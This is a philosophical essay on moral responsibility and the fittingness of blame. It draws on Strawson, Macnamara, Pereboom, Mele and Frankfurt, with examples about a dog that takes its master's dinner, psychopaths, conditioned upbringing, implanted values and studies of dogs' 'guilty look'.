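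Stephen Darwall developed the idea of a demand further in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You might get him to see that you are in pain, which is bad and which he is well placed to end, or you might demand that he move, as someone entitled to demand it. Darwall calls the reason you give him in the second case "second-personal", because it depends on one person's authority to make a claim on another. If a dog standing on its owner's foot moves when she yelps, it may be responding to her distress. It could respond to her demand only if it recognised that she was entitled to make it.

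In a 2007 paper on moral address, David Shoemaker added that resentment is an invitation to its target to feel what the victim feels. On this view, the target must be capable of what he calls identifying empathy as well as able to understand demands.

These requirements are easier to understand from the responses we expect when we blame someone. Sliwa's *Reverse-Engineering Blame* describes blaming as a practice in which we accuse people, ask them to explain themselves or request an apology, and they may reply with explanations, excuses, justifications or apologies. Any of these would be a relevant reply if the master asked his guest what he was thinking. The dog may look sorry, but it can't give any of these replies.

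### What the argument from communication proves

Macnamara found a common structure, which she calls the argument from communication, in the arguments of Watson, Darwall and Shoemaker. It starts from the claim that morally responsible agents are those eligible to be blamed. Blame, in the form of resentment or indignation, is addressed to the wrongdoer. An eligible addressee must be able to do what the role involves, just as a man who could not make a promise could not be a groom. The role involves sincerely acknowledging the fault, which typically means feeling guilty, apologising and making amends. Feeling guilty requires moral competence, the ability to appreciate the force of moral considerations. So responsible agents must have moral competence.

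This argument depends on who responds to the blame and how. Macnamara gives the example of telling her children to clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears and does it for them, the rooms are clean but the children have not responded to the demand. Similarly, a fine that leads a thief to stop stealing may end the shopkeeper's losses without meeting the demand expressed by the shopkeeper's resentment.

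T. M. Scanlon objected that people often keep their resentment to themselves, and that a private feeling is not a communication. Macnamara replies that "communication" can mean either sending a message or the message itself. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it is in the garage. In her view, a message is something that represents something and has the function of getting a recipient to accept or act on what it represents.

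Macnamara uses a standard account of functions in philosophy of science to show that resentment has this function. Pumping blood is a function of hearts because hearts did it in the past and that helps to explain why there are hearts now. Similarly, she argues, visible resentment has often made wrongdoers feel guilty, and their guilt has led them to apologise and repair their relationships. These repairs have held communities together. People who grow up in such communities come to care about morality, and without that concern they would not feel resentment. So the guilt that resentment produced in the past helps to explain why people still feel resentment.

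The evidence for this story is thin at one important point. Macnamara cites research showing that signs of distress often evoke sympathy and that angry faces make people afraid. But she acknowledges that there is no specific evidence that resentful faces make people feel guilty, and relies instead on everyday experience, which suggests that they sometimes do. The findings about anger fit at least as well with a different function, which is to frighten offenders into stopping. If anger has often done this, that presumably also helps explain why people still get angry, and anger can frighten a dog as easily as a guest.

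Macnamara mentions in a note that a critic might say resentment seeks some response that requires no moral competence, but she sets the objection aside because nobody had yet made it in print. Her account lets her answer that resentment represents someone as having done wrong and guilt represents oneself as having done wrong, whereas fear only represents something as dangerous, so a frightened offender has not accepted what the resentment represents. This seems right, but it implies that resentment differs from a growl more in what it represents than in the history of its effects.

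Macnamara compares blaming someone who lacks the relevant capacities to promising a donkey a carrot, an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A donkey is the wrong sort of creature to receive a promise, but the promise need not contain anything false, and the donkey may well get its carrot. So the argument from communication, by itself, shows only that resentment towards the dog is misdirected. It doesn't establish the further conclusion of the numbered argument, that the resentment also *misrepresents* the dog.

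The idea of owing can fill this gap. Resenting the dog for taking the chops involves thinking that it owed its master some regard for his dinner. That thought is false if a creature can't owe something it is unable to recognise as a claim on it. Michael McKenna reaches a similar result by combining the two approaches. As Macnamara describes his view, people without moral competence cannot show the kind of ill will that blame attributes to them, so blame always misrepresents them. This version seems stronger to me than one that relies on address alone, because it applies even when nobody is trying to communicate.

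### Silent blame and blame of the dead

Most blame never reaches the person blamed. In *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, Brink and Nelkin list silent blame, blame from afar and blame of the dead as ordinary parts of mental life, and doubt that a theory of blame should start with what people say to each other face to face.

McKenna starts there because he thinks of blame as a turn in a conversation. In his example, Leslie tells a prejudiced joke, Daphne shows her indignation or leaves Leslie out of a lunch invitation, and Leslie then apologises or defends herself. He regards private blame as a lesser case that we understand by reference to public blame. In *What's the Point of Blame* (2017), Miranda Fricker similarly treats communicative blame as the basic form. She thinks its point is to bring the blamer's and the wrongdoer's moral understanding closer together.

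Brink and Nelkin object that this gets the order of explanation wrong. Fully understanding sadness includes knowing how people express it, but nobody concludes that sadness is basically a way of communicating. They contrast blame with promising, where the spoken case does seem to come first, since we can make sense of a silent promise only by imagining the words. They also point out that Daphne might respond to the joke by sincerely asking whether Leslie understood what it implied. Her question would be an intelligible next turn in the conversation, but it would be odd to call it blame.

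In Brink and Nelkin's account, the core of blame is always an aversive attitude towards someone, based on the belief that they are blameworthy. This core normally leads to resentment, reproaches or demands, depending on the circumstances. The account explains how blame can be silent and have no audience, but it doesn't justify the master's resentment of his dog, because that resentment still depends on believing that the dog is blameworthy. Brink and Nelkin say that the blame they are discussing presupposes a responsible agent.

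The dead are a harder case for communicative theories because they can't receive communication. In *Blaming the dead*, Jefferson accepts that they pose at least an apparent problem for anyone who thinks blame aims to communicate with wrongdoers or improve them, but she argues that we can make sense of blaming the dead and justify it. Macnamara concedes that her own argument implies that blaming the dead is misdirected. She explains its appeal by saying that blame is also backward-looking, and in this respect can be perfectly accurate, since Nero was a responsible agent when he acted.

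Her concession seems unnecessary if the demand for regard is in force before anyone violates it, as Strawson's account suggests. The people of Rome already demanded that Nero not burn their houses, and he could have recognised that demand in time to comply. Blame depends on whether he had that capacity when he acted. Suppose, conversely, that the girl who ate her brother's cake at four is now thirty. She would understand a reproach, and might even apologise, but it would be absurd for her brother to resent her just because she can understand the reproach now.

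### People who will not listen

Matthew Talbert raised a different objection in 2008. Prisoners in Nazi concentration camps surely blamed their guards, he wrote, and their blame was not pointless when it failed to move hardened killers. If blame can be appropriate when there is no prospect of a response, perhaps it can also be appropriate towards someone incapable of responding.

Watson answered that a Nazi or a gangster is unreachable in a very different way from a psychopath. A Nazi or a gangster occasionally returns to a moral point of view, and he can because he already cares about some people and some values. Watson supposes that a psychopath has no such concern to return to. Macnamara adds that Talbert has mistaken a symptom, the lack of a response, for the problem. Blame is misdirected when its target lacks the capacity to respond, and the guard has that capacity, however badly he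 uses it.

Critics of Watson have a better example in the "incorrigible" slave owner, whom a review in the online law journal Jotwell describes as unable to appreciate his slaves' moral demands. The slaves' resentment hardly seems mistaken. But his inability may be limited to them. If he keeps promises to his neighbours and is ashamed when he lets them down, he understands what it is for someone to have a claim on him, and has either refused to apply that understanding to his slaves or been brought up not to. If he has never understood this in any relationship, he is much more like the psychopath, and the intuition that he owes his slaves an answer is less secure.

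De Mesel (2020), in *Addressed Blame and Hostility*, discusses Benjamin Bagley's dilemma about making angry demands even of a person who can listen. If the offender would accept the demand after thinking clearly, hostility seems unnecessary, and if he would not, addressing him seems futile. Bagley, drawing on Bernard Williams, answers that there is sometimes no settled fact about what a person would conclude after thinking clearly, and that blaming him may help to settle it by treating him as though he already accepted the reason behind the demand. For example, a careless friend who half wants to be considerate might become more so because others expect it of him. This could work only on someone who has some concern for other people's regard, and not on an offender who wants only to avoid a penalty.

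### Psychopaths

Psychopaths, on the usual description, respond to some kinds of reasons but not others. A psychopath who delays a robbery because the police are watching is responding to a reason, but the harm to his victim may not strike him as a reason at all. In this respect he resembles the dog that wants food and no shouting, though he could explain well why theft is wrong.

In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether such speeches show any understanding. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, and its signs include manipulativeness, habitual lying and a profound lack of empathy and remorse. People above the usual diagnostic threshold make up less than one percent of the population but commit a large share of violent crime. Psychopaths are good at saying what others want to hear, so their moral statements are poor evidence of what they appreciate.

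Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators therefore gave prisoners a test that is hard to fake. In a priming task, participants see a word just before something they have to respond to, and their automatic reaction to the word affects their response. Among prisoners who scored low on psychopathy, words for moral wrongs, such as "murder", triggered negative responses in under a second. Among those who scored high, this effect was much weaker or absent, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them. In his view, psychopaths' actions are attributable to them because the actions express stable vices, but psychopaths are not accountable for them. He would have courts find them not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure institutions designed for management and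 treatment.

The test rules out the simple explanation that psychopaths react weakly to everything bad. But a quick negative reaction may be neither necessary nor sufficient for recognising a moral reason. A detective who has investigated murders for thirty years might barely react to the word "murder" and still know exactly why murder is wrong. Someone with a strict upbringing may flinch at the word "divorce" long after deciding that there is nothing wrong with it. A more direct test would be to vary the moral reasons, keep the risks and rewards to the offender constant, and see whether his choices change.

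Real psychopaths also may not fit the usual description of a shrewd person who sees every reason except the moral ones. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* argues that their incapacity for moral reasoning is evidence of wider deficits in the rational capacities that accountability requires. If so, they may also handle their own interests badly, and the shrewd psychopath is partly a philosopher's invention, though still useful for finding out what a theory requires.

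Scanlon, Smith and Talbert would blame him. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon argues that to blame people is to revise one's attitudes towards them because their own attitudes damage the relationship. If a colleague cheats you without a second thought, you may stop trusting him and lose interest in hearing about his holidays. You can do this even if he can't appreciate your complaint. In Smith's account, which Macnamara sets out, blame also protests against the claim, implicit in the wrongdoer's action, that the victim doesn't matter. Smith thinks this protest seeks acknowledgement from the wrongdoer, the rest of the moral community, or both, which is why people today can still protest against slaveholders.

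On these accounts, the shrewd psychopath is a fitting target of blame. He knows that he is hurting someone and treats it as no reason to stop, and his victim can reasonably see contempt in that. Watson and Macnamara would say that she is right to find him cruel but can't hold him to account. The disagreement depends largely on whether ignoring a reason that one cannot see amounts to rejecting it. A colour-blind man who walks past a red warning light has not defied it. But if he knows what the light means to everyone else, as the psychopath knows what pain means to everyone else, it is harder to say that he has simply missed something.

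Neither side in this dispute has to blame the dog. Scanlon, Smith and Talbert all hold that blame requires a general competence with reasons, because only someone who can judge what counts as a reason can judge that another person's pain doesn't count as one. A master who stops leaving food within the dog's reach is responding to what the dog does, not to a judgement it made about him.

### Which reasons must the target recognise?

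The theories set different minimum requirements for blame, and three imaginary offenders are enough to tell them apart. They are the dog that wants only to be fed and not shouted at, the shrewd psychopath, and an adult who keeps her promises on principle and is sorry when she breaks them, but cannot share other people's feelings.

| What the target must be able to do | The dog | The psychopath | The adult without empathy |
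|---|---|---|---|
| Judge what counts as a reason (Scanlon, Smith, Talbert) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recognise a moral demand (Watson, Wallace, Darwall) | No | No | Yes |
| Recognise the demand and share the victim's feelings (Shoemaker in 2007) | No | No | No |

Requiring empathy for blame seems too strict. If an adult without empathy forgets to collect a friend from hospital, she can still see that he was relying on her, admit that she let him down and make it up to him. If someone told him not to bother resenting her, he would have good reason to feel insulted on her behalf. Her difficulty may affect how he puts his complaint, but she can understand the complaint itself.

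Exempting people from blame can harm them in ways that are easy to overlook. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) describes critics who object to excluding neurodivergent people from the moral community, and criticizes philosophers for seldom discussing such objections. Someone who wrongly exempts an adult treats her as a thing to manage, and may stop listening to her. Yet a person who can't answer for her own actions may still have a valid complaint about how others treated her. *The Moral Addressor Account of Moral Agency* argues that people can take part in moral life by making demands as well as by answering them, so many of those we usually exempt may still count as moral agents.

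The choice between the two weaker requirements depends on what the blamer wants to do. If the blamer wants to withdraw trust from someone who has shown contempt, it may be enough that he can judge what counts as a reason. Accountability involves demanding that he answer for his contempt, so it requires that he can see another person's claim as a reason, at least in some cases. He need not recognise every moral reason, or even the one he ignored, since requiring that would excuse a slave owner for the blindness his slaves resent. Fischer and Ravizza's condition, that a person must be receptive to some moral reasons, is about right. But if *Responsibility status of the psychopath* is correct, nearly the same people may meet each requirement, and the choice will matter more for learners whose abilities are combined differently from ours.

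### Vargas, McGeer and the right kind of effect

Some philosophers who reject Strawson's argument against justifying blame by its usefulness still agree that the dog is exempt from blame. One is Manuel Vargas, whose *Building Better Beings* (2013) defends praise and blame as a practice that cultivates responsible agents. Within the practice, we ask only whether the person had the relevant capacities and fell short, so Vargas doesn't have to excuse a thief just because blaming that thief would do no good.

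Victoria McGeer also gives blame a forward-looking justification. She thinks that when we blame people, we challenge them to use their capacities by explaining themselves, reconsidering what they did and doing better next time. On her view, people maintain and extend their sensitivity to reasons partly because others keep expecting it of them.

Schlick had no good answer to the case of the trained dog, because he thought any influence on the offender's motives was enough to justify blame. Vargas and McGeer can answer that shouting at the dog changes what it does without making it more sensitive to other people's claims, so the shouting lacks the kind of effect that justifies blame.

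This restriction follows from what they want blame to achieve, so they have a reason for it besides excluding the dog. Suppose an injection and a reproach would each stop a thief from stealing for the rest of his life. Someone who cares only about theft has no reason to prefer the reproach, but Vargas does, because only the reproach could help the thief see what was wrong with stealing, which might also affect how he treats his tenants. Vargas's aim can still favour scolding a child slightly before she can respond to reasons, though according to the numbered argument, resentment would misrepresent her.

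### Queloz on what blame does and what justifies it

In "The Self-Effacing Functionality of Blame" (2021), Matthieu Queloz argues that blame has a useful function but could not serve it if people blamed one another for the sake of its effects. An offender who hears "I am blaming you because it will improve you" can reply that it won't, which shifts the conversation from what he did to whether blame works. For blame to affect him in the right way, the blamer has to be responding to the wrong itself. Queloz concludes that the reasons that make people blameworthy justify blaming them, and that blame's function explains why we have the practice but does not justify it.

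Friendship is similar. Having friends may be good for one's health, but someone who chooses friends for that reason is unlikely to have many. Vargas could accept all this and still say that usefulness justifies the practice of blame as a whole. A football referee may believe that the offside rule exists to make matches more exciting, but he still shouldn't ignore an offside because the goal would be exciting. If people can separate the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for acting within it as easily as a referee does, Queloz has shown that usefulness is a bad reason for blaming someone on a particular occasion, but not that it is irrelevant to whether we should blame people at all.

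The master does not have this difficulty. He can shout at the dog solely for the effect, and the shouting will work just as well.

### Pereboom: nobody deserves blame

Derk Pereboom would tell the master not to resent the guest either. In *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), he denies that anyone ever deserves blame in what he calls the basic sense, which means deserving it simply for knowingly doing wrong, regardless of any good the blame might do. He argues that if our actions result from causes beyond our control, we lack the control that such desert requires, and that adding some chance to the causes would not give it to us.

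How strongly this counts against resentment depends on whether resentment includes the thought that its target deserves to suffer. If it does, and Pereboom is right, then resentment is wrong about everyone it targets, and the ability to respond to reasons cannot make the guest a fitting target. Rudy-Hiller thinks philosophers who disagree about this question have been using one name for two subjects. Some want to know what could justify making wrongdoers suffer, and for them free will is essential. Others want to understand how people respond to one another's good or ill will, which he argues has nothing to do with deserved suffering. He admits that Strawson connected the two by treating a readiness to see the offender suffer as part of the same range of attitudes, but thinks Strawson had not fully understood the consequences of his own view.

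Rudy-Hiller goes further than Scanlon or Smith. He says, and defends elsewhere, that people can be responsible in the interpersonal sense without the kind of control that consists in reasons-responsiveness. This claim would be hard to extend to the dog, because ill will towards someone involves some view, however dim, of how much that person matters, and a learner that responds only to conditioning has no such view.

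Pereboom would keep a form of blame that consists in moral protest, in which we ask wrongdoers to explain what they did. Its aims are to protect those at risk, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer's character. The host could therefore still ask his guest why he took the chops, hoping that trying to answer would make the guest think differently about it. The dog can't respond to such a question, so the host would do better to lock the food in a cupboard.

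## Whether a conditioned past removes responsibility

Suppose the guest answers that he grew up in a house where anyone who waited for permission went hungry. He learned from years of hunger and relief to take food whenever he saw it, though he now fully understands that the chops were someone else's dinner. He is describing operant conditioning, and the host has to decide whether blame depends only on what the guest can do now or also on how he came to be that way.

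Conditioning alone can't excuse the guest, or it would excuse everybody. The host's parents taught him to wait his turn before he could understand why, by praising him when he waited and taking his plate away when he didn't. If the guest's past excuses him, it must be because of something more specific than conditioning.

### Habit before reason

Aristotle thought that good character has to begin with habituation, which means learning to act well by repeatedly doing so. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he compares this to learning a craft. People become builders by building, and they become just by doing just things. Early training also teaches children what to enjoy and dislike, and he thought argument had little effect on people without it. He compares a pupil's soul to ground that needs preparing before it can nourish seed.

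Habituation in Aristotle's sense should produce more than the habits that psychologists test for. A rat with such a habit keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Aristotle's just person does the just thing willingly, whereas a merely self-controlled person does it while wishing to do something else.

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Zettel* (1967) that every explanation has its foundation in training. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he imagines builders whose whole language is a few words for building materials. Their children learn it by training, for which he uses a German word normally used for animals. Even pointing works only if the learner responds to it in a certain way. When the mother at the kerb points to a car, her daughter has to look from the wrist towards the fingertip and beyond. If she looked the other way, she would need correcting, and an explanation would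 help only if she already responded correctly to some other word or gesture.

In *Reason and Habit* (1974), the British philosopher of education R. S. Peters described what he called the paradox of moral education. Children have to "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition", but years of doing as they are told look like poor preparation for thinking for themselves. Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke’s Second Perfection*, points out that this is not a logical paradox. A learner can lack an ability at first and have it later without contradiction, but how habit could help still needs explaining.

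Vigani argues in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education* that the puzzle arises from assuming that habituation is mindless. Howard Curzer, for example, interprets Aristotle as separating habituation from teaching, because Aristotle compares habituation to preparing the ground before sowing. Vigani replies that Aristotle wanted habituation to continue into adulthood, long after teaching has begun, and that he thought it required good teachers. If it were mechanical, it would only require people to enforce the rules. Her main example is the habit of saying "please" and "thank you", which she thinks takes some thought, since a child whose father asks "What do you say?" has to notice whether she is asking for something or has just received it.

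A child could learn good manners intelligently and still never question them. Peters partly answered this by distinguishing the content of morality from its rational form. The content consists of a culture's particular rules, while the form comes from general principles such as impartiality and the consideration of people's interests (Cuypers, 2014). A girl can learn by habit not to take her brother's things, and later use the principles to ask whether the rule is a good one. But the distinction doesn't explain how she becomes able to act on the answer.

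Harðarson finds a fuller explanation in John Locke. Locke described a drunkard who sees that he is ruining his health and his estate but still goes to the tavern at the usual hour. Locke thought people act on whatever makes them most uneasy, and the drunkard's thirst makes him more uneasy than his knowledge of the harm does. On this view, a reason can change what people do only if thinking about it makes them uneasy enough. People can put off acting on a desire while they think, but this takes practice, and they need habits that give their conclusions some force. Locke wanted parents to get children used to obeying other people's reason so that they would later obey their own. He also wanted children to love praise and fear disgrace, so that parents could build true moral principles on those feelings.

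Locke's theory explains how conditioning could help to create the capacity that blame requires, although some commentators regard it as a programme for controlling children. A child who learned only to love praise could certainly be controlled by whoever praised her. But if the mother has used stickers to train her daughter to wait ten seconds before eating anything, the girl has time to remember who the cake belongs to.

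### Scolding children a little early

Strawson thought that parents who scold a young child are rehearsing holding her responsible, and that these rehearsals gradually turn into the real thing. He also thought it would be grotesque to suppose that a child's behaviour gradually stops having causes as she grows up. Her behaviour may have causes at thirty just as it did at four, but by thirty she can understand and act on more.

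Parents often treat children as slightly more capable than they are. A mother may say "You knew that was your brother's" to a younger child in a tone that would suit a nine-year-old. McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, calls such attitudes "proleptic" because they help bring about the ability they presuppose. In her view, when we tell someone "You could have done otherwise", we are partly exhorting them to do better, which helps make what we say true.

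McGeer argues that such blame is deserved because people deserve the feedback they need to develop, and we fail to respect them if we withhold it. This is a good reason to scold the girl, but not to resent her. A piano teacher who tells a pupil "You can play this" may give her just the encouragement she needs, but the teacher still shouldn't hold last week's wrong notes against her because she can play the piece now. Similarly, if the girl could not yet see her brother's claim as a reason when she ate the cake, resenting her for eating it would misrepresent her, even if the scolding gave her that ability within a minute. It could still be fitting to demand that she look at her brother now, listen to him and say sorry, if she can understand this much. A scolding can combine this fitting demand with a premature verdict on what she did.

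Brandenburg (2021) draws a similar line in *Consequentialism and the Responsibility of Children*. She thinks adults should take a "nurturing stance" towards young children, expecting them to take part in moral learning without holding them responsible for the harm they did. Brandenburg doubts that we can tell from theories like McGeer's when responsibility begins. A toddler who obeys a rule only to keep out of trouble may come to accept it for moral reasons years later. If people are responsible whenever holding them to rules develops their moral abilities, it is unclear why the delay should matter. McGeer does require some initial moral ability, but Brandenburg notes that very young children already share things and comfort others, so this requirement may not exclude many children.

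Brandenburg thinks an important difference between adults and young children is that adults can disagree with a reproach and stand by their disagreement. If a friend thinks his lie was harmless, you may avoid him or accept that you have different standards. A three-year-old who won't share her toys can disagree, but she can't defend a view about property or face what would follow from living by it. Brandenburg would also shield teenagers from some of the consequences of their views, because childhood is partly a time for trying views out.

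Brandenburg discusses Svirsky's suggestion that a child can be responsible to her parents before she is responsible to the wider moral community. The girl might then owe her mother an explanation for the cake, though a neighbour would have no right to ask for one. Behdadi (2024), in *Blame as participant anger*, argues that young children can take part in the practice of holding people responsible. If so, the brother's complaint may count as real blame, even if his sister is too young to be a fitting target.

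### Values that somebody else installed

Habituation helps to form a child's judgement, but people could also use conditioning to replace an adult's. In Alfred Mele's best-known example, a philosopher named Ann works twelve hours a day because she loves philosophy. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after careful thought, that other things matter more. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires experts to give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth wakes up eager to work and, on reflection, approves of the change. Mele thinks she now has only "ersatz self-government", though nothing in her present state of mind distinguishes her from Ann.

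Beth has done nothing wrong, so her case doesn't directly test blame. Miller, in *Answerability, Blameworthiness, and History*, gives a darker version of it as an objection to Angela Smith, who thinks people are answerable for attitudes that reflect their own judgements. Smith argued that people wouldn't be answerable for an attitude implanted by a mad scientist, because it would have no connection with their own view of things.

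In Miller's example, the scientists implant the view as well. Jason is a kind young man who devotes his life to charity. One night, neuroscientists replace the values that make him kind with a coherent new set, all based on the conviction that the world would be better without weak people. He keeps his memories and concludes that he must finally have seen the truth about the people he used to help. He could defend his contempt if challenged, but for a year no argument will seem to him a good enough reason to give it up. Miller thinks it would be a mistake to resent Jason shortly after the operation.

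If Jason is blameless, his inability to change his mind can't be the whole explanation. Miller also describes Kate, who values helping people so strongly that no amount of reflection could make her stop. Mele calls values like hers "unsheddable". Most people would give Kate credit for her kindness, and they would probably blame someone who had become just as unshakeably cruel through his own choices.

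### Two carers with the same mind

To compare the theories, imagine two carers, Nora and Tessa, who work nights in a nursing home. Both ignore the bells of residents they consider weak, and both approve of their own contempt for them. Neither could give up this outlook in the coming year. But both keep their promises to friends and would help a resident who was choking, so they can recognise moral reasons and sometimes act on them. Nora developed her outlook over twenty years, by choosing her company and dismissing her sister's objections. Tessa was devoted to the residents until last night, when intruders did to her what the neuroscientists did to Jason. This morning the two women think the same way and are capable of the same things.

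Harry Frankfurt would hold both Nora and Tessa responsible. He compared two drug addicts who have the same craving and will both give in to it. One is glad to have the craving, while the other wishes he didn't and feels helpless against it. Frankfurt thought the willing addict acts freely in a way the unwilling one does not, because he endorses the desire that moves him. Both women are like the willing addict. In a 2002 reply to Fischer, Frankfurt wrote that if people act wholeheartedly on a desire, how they came to have it doesn't matter to their responsibility.

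This fits the residents' experience, since they meet the same contempt from both carers. It fits less well with her family's likely view that somebody has done something terrible to Tessa. Michael McKenna defends what philosophers call the hard line on such cases. Nobody fully controls how they acquire their values, so Tessa may be just as responsible as anyone else, despite the strange way she acquired hers.

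Mele holds that Nora is responsible and Tessa is not. Tessa could already examine and revise her own values, but the intruders bypassed that ability and left her unable to undo the result. Nora can't change now either, but she used the same ability for twenty years to become what she is.

This also helps separate manipulation from ordinary upbringing. Parents who train a small child can't bypass an ability she doesn't have yet, and good training helps her develop it. The hard case is a child whose parents trained her in contempt from birth. Unlike Tessa, she has no earlier values for anyone to restore. It seems to matter more whether her upbringing left her able to question what it taught her. If it did, her childhood is a reason for pity and perhaps for milder blame, but not for exempting her altogether.

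**Fischer and Ravizza.** Fischer and Ravizza object that brainwashing could produce exactly the structure of desires that Frankfurt describes. They require the process behind an action to be the agent's own, as well as suitably responsive to reasons. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it, which involves three things:

1. They see themselves as the source of what they do.
2. They accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for it.
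3. They base this view of themselves on evidence.

Most people meet these conditions as they grow up, partly because their parents treat them as fair targets of blame and they learn to see themselves that way. Scolding children before they meet the conditions would therefore help make it fair to blame them later.

Nora took responsibility for her ordinary deliberation long ago, and that covers what she does now. Fischer and Ravizza would say that Tessa's contempt comes from a different process, which she doesn't know about and has never accepted as her own. But Tessa also took responsibility for her deliberation long ago, and she would say that she is deliberating now as she always has. As with Mele's example of the man who is afraid to leave his house, the verdict depends on when two processes count as the same. The theory also seems to excuse anyone who sincerely denies that people may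 fairly blame him, which might include Pereboom, who thinks that nobody deserves blame.

The verdicts on Tessa may change with time. Suppose that after a year she learns what the intruders did and becomes able to give up her new values. She thinks it over carefully with her sister's help and decides to keep them.

| | Nora | Tessa the next morning | Tessa after reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
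| Mele | Responsible | Not responsible | Probably responsible |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Responsible | Not responsible | Responsible if she accepts the process as her own |

Pereboom thinks such cases threaten Nora's responsibility too. He describes four versions of a murder by a man called Plum, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning by something like radio. In the second, they have merely programmed him to reason as he does. In the third, his upbringing and culture have determined his character, and in the fourth he is an ordinary person in a world where prior causes make every event inevitable. Plum seems not to be responsible in the first case. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between one case and the next, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of them.

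McKenna would reason in the other direction, concluding from Plum's responsibility in the fourth case that he is also responsible in the first. Others reply that the neuroscientists' manipulation excuses Plum for some reason other than that it determines what he does. Mele's idea of bypassing suggests such a reason in Tessa's case, since the intruders overrode a judgement that was already working. That reason may not apply to a version of Plum whom neuroscientists designed from the start. But it shows that someone can excuse Tessa without also excusing everyone because of their upbringing.

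A person's history can also count against them. Aristotle held that people can be responsible for being careless if their earlier choices made them careless. For the same reason, we may blame a man for what he does when drunk, even though he could not control himself at the time, if he got drunk freely.

### What to ask about a learner's past

A host who followed Frankfurt would ask whether his guest approves of his own urge to take food whenever he sees it. If the guest does, his hungry childhood is no excuse, but if he hates the urge and it overpowers him, he is more like the unwilling addict. By the same rule, someone judging any learner would find out whether it endorses what it did, and would use its training record only as evidence of that. A dog would not be responsible under this rule, since it presumably has no view about its own desires.

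Following Mele, the host would ask whether the training bypassed the guest's existing ability to judge and revise his values, and whether he could later have given up what it taught him. The guest was a child at the time and has had years to reconsider, so he probably has no excuse. If a learner never had that ability, the training could not have bypassed it, so any exemption has to rest on what the learner cannot do now.

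Fischer and Ravizza's rule is to look for evidence that the learner has come to see itself as the source of its actions and as a fair target of blame. The host may already have such evidence. If the guest sincerely apologised last month for eating all the cheese, he can hardly deny that he is responsible for this kind of behaviour.

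## Judging animals

Garthoff judges frogs and dogs differently, although philosophers who write about responsibility usually exempt all animals from it. He thinks people can at most condition a frog. Its owner should care for its needs but has no reason to address it or listen to it. A dog can come to understand how to act better, so it can transgress, and its owner may rebuke it. However, Garthoff writes that an animal may understand some of its behaviour "but not its own mind". A dog cannot examine whether its reasons justify what it did, so it has no moral obligations.

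This grants dogs more than the usual exemption does. If a dog is only something to manage, an owner who shouts at it need only ask whether shouting works and whether it is cruel. A rebuke in Garthoff's sense can also be undeserved, because the dog may not have transgressed. Suppose the master has let the dog eat scraps from the counter for a year and now shouts at it for taking the chops. The shouting may work, but the dog has not transgressed, because it had no chance to learn that chops were different. Even when a dog has transgressed, Garthoff thinks it is too much to expect the dog to justify itself or apologise.

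Garthoff argues that obligations belong to relationships in which each side can ask the other for reasons and assess the reply. On this view, a dog that understands a rule and breaks it has not thereby done wrong. The dog can judge its own behavior by a standard, as Ryle's recruit judges his own shots, but it can't go on to question the standard as the recruit could.

Garthoff concedes that scientists do not know exactly which animals understand things or draw inferences. His verdict on the frog is therefore partly a prediction, which a devaluation test could help check. Suppose a frog learns to jump at a target to get crickets, and crickets later make it ill in a different place. If it then jumped at the target less from the first trial, it would seem to be acting on an expectation, and its owner would have some reason to reconsider. If frogs that clearly no longer wanted crickets repeatedly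 failed to jump less, that would support Garthoff.

Dogs can extend a lesson to new cases, as when a guide dog refuses to step in front of an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. It is much less certain that any dog leaves food alone because the food belongs to someone else, though many owners think they can tell from their dog's face.

### What the guilty look tracks

Owners often report that a dog looks guilty before anyone has found the damage. If they are right, the dog may have judged its own conduct by a rule. But a dog that misbehaves at home is usually scolded for it, so it is hard to tell whether the dog is reacting to the misdeed or to the scolding.

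Horowitz (2009), in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"*, separated the effect of a dog's disobedience from the effect of its owner's scolding. She filmed 14 dogs over a series of trials. In each one, the owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Then either the dog ate the treat or the experimenter took it away. When the owners came back, some scolded their dogs and others greeted them warmly. Horowitz had misinformed some of the owners about what had happened. She looked for the behaviours that owners associate with guilt, such as lowering the head and looking away.

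Dogs that had eaten the treat looked no guiltier than dogs that had not. Dogs looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, whatever they had done, and the most intense looks came from dogs that had not eaten the treat but were scolded. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs’ ‘guilty look’ influenced by the dogs’ action ...?*, suggest that a dog that has eaten the treat may expect a scolding, while an innocent dog is surprised by it and so more frightened. If they are right, the dogs did connect what they had done with what would follow, like the imaginary dog that wants food and no shouting, but making that connection is still very different from feeling guilty.

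Owners might notice things in their own dogs that a researcher scoring a film would miss, so in a 2012 study the ethologist Julie Hecht and two colleagues asked owners to judge whether their dogs had eaten forbidden food while the owners were out. Overall, the owners did better than chance. But the dogs had chosen whether to eat, and the owners had already watched them in an earlier round, so an owner who knew that her dog tended to steal food could guess correctly without looking at it. When the researchers considered only the owners most likely to have relied on the dog's greeting, those owners did no better than chance.

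Ostojić and colleagues removed this shortcut by randomly choosing which dogs would get the chance to eat. They tested 96 dogs in Croatia, usually with ham. The experimenter either removed the food or let the dog eat it. For half the dogs in each group, the experimenter also put food back where both dog and owner would see it. This tested the idea that dogs react to the evidence of a misdeed, such as an empty plate, regardless of who emptied it. The owner then watched the dog for ten seconds without speaking to or touching it, and said whether it had eaten the food.

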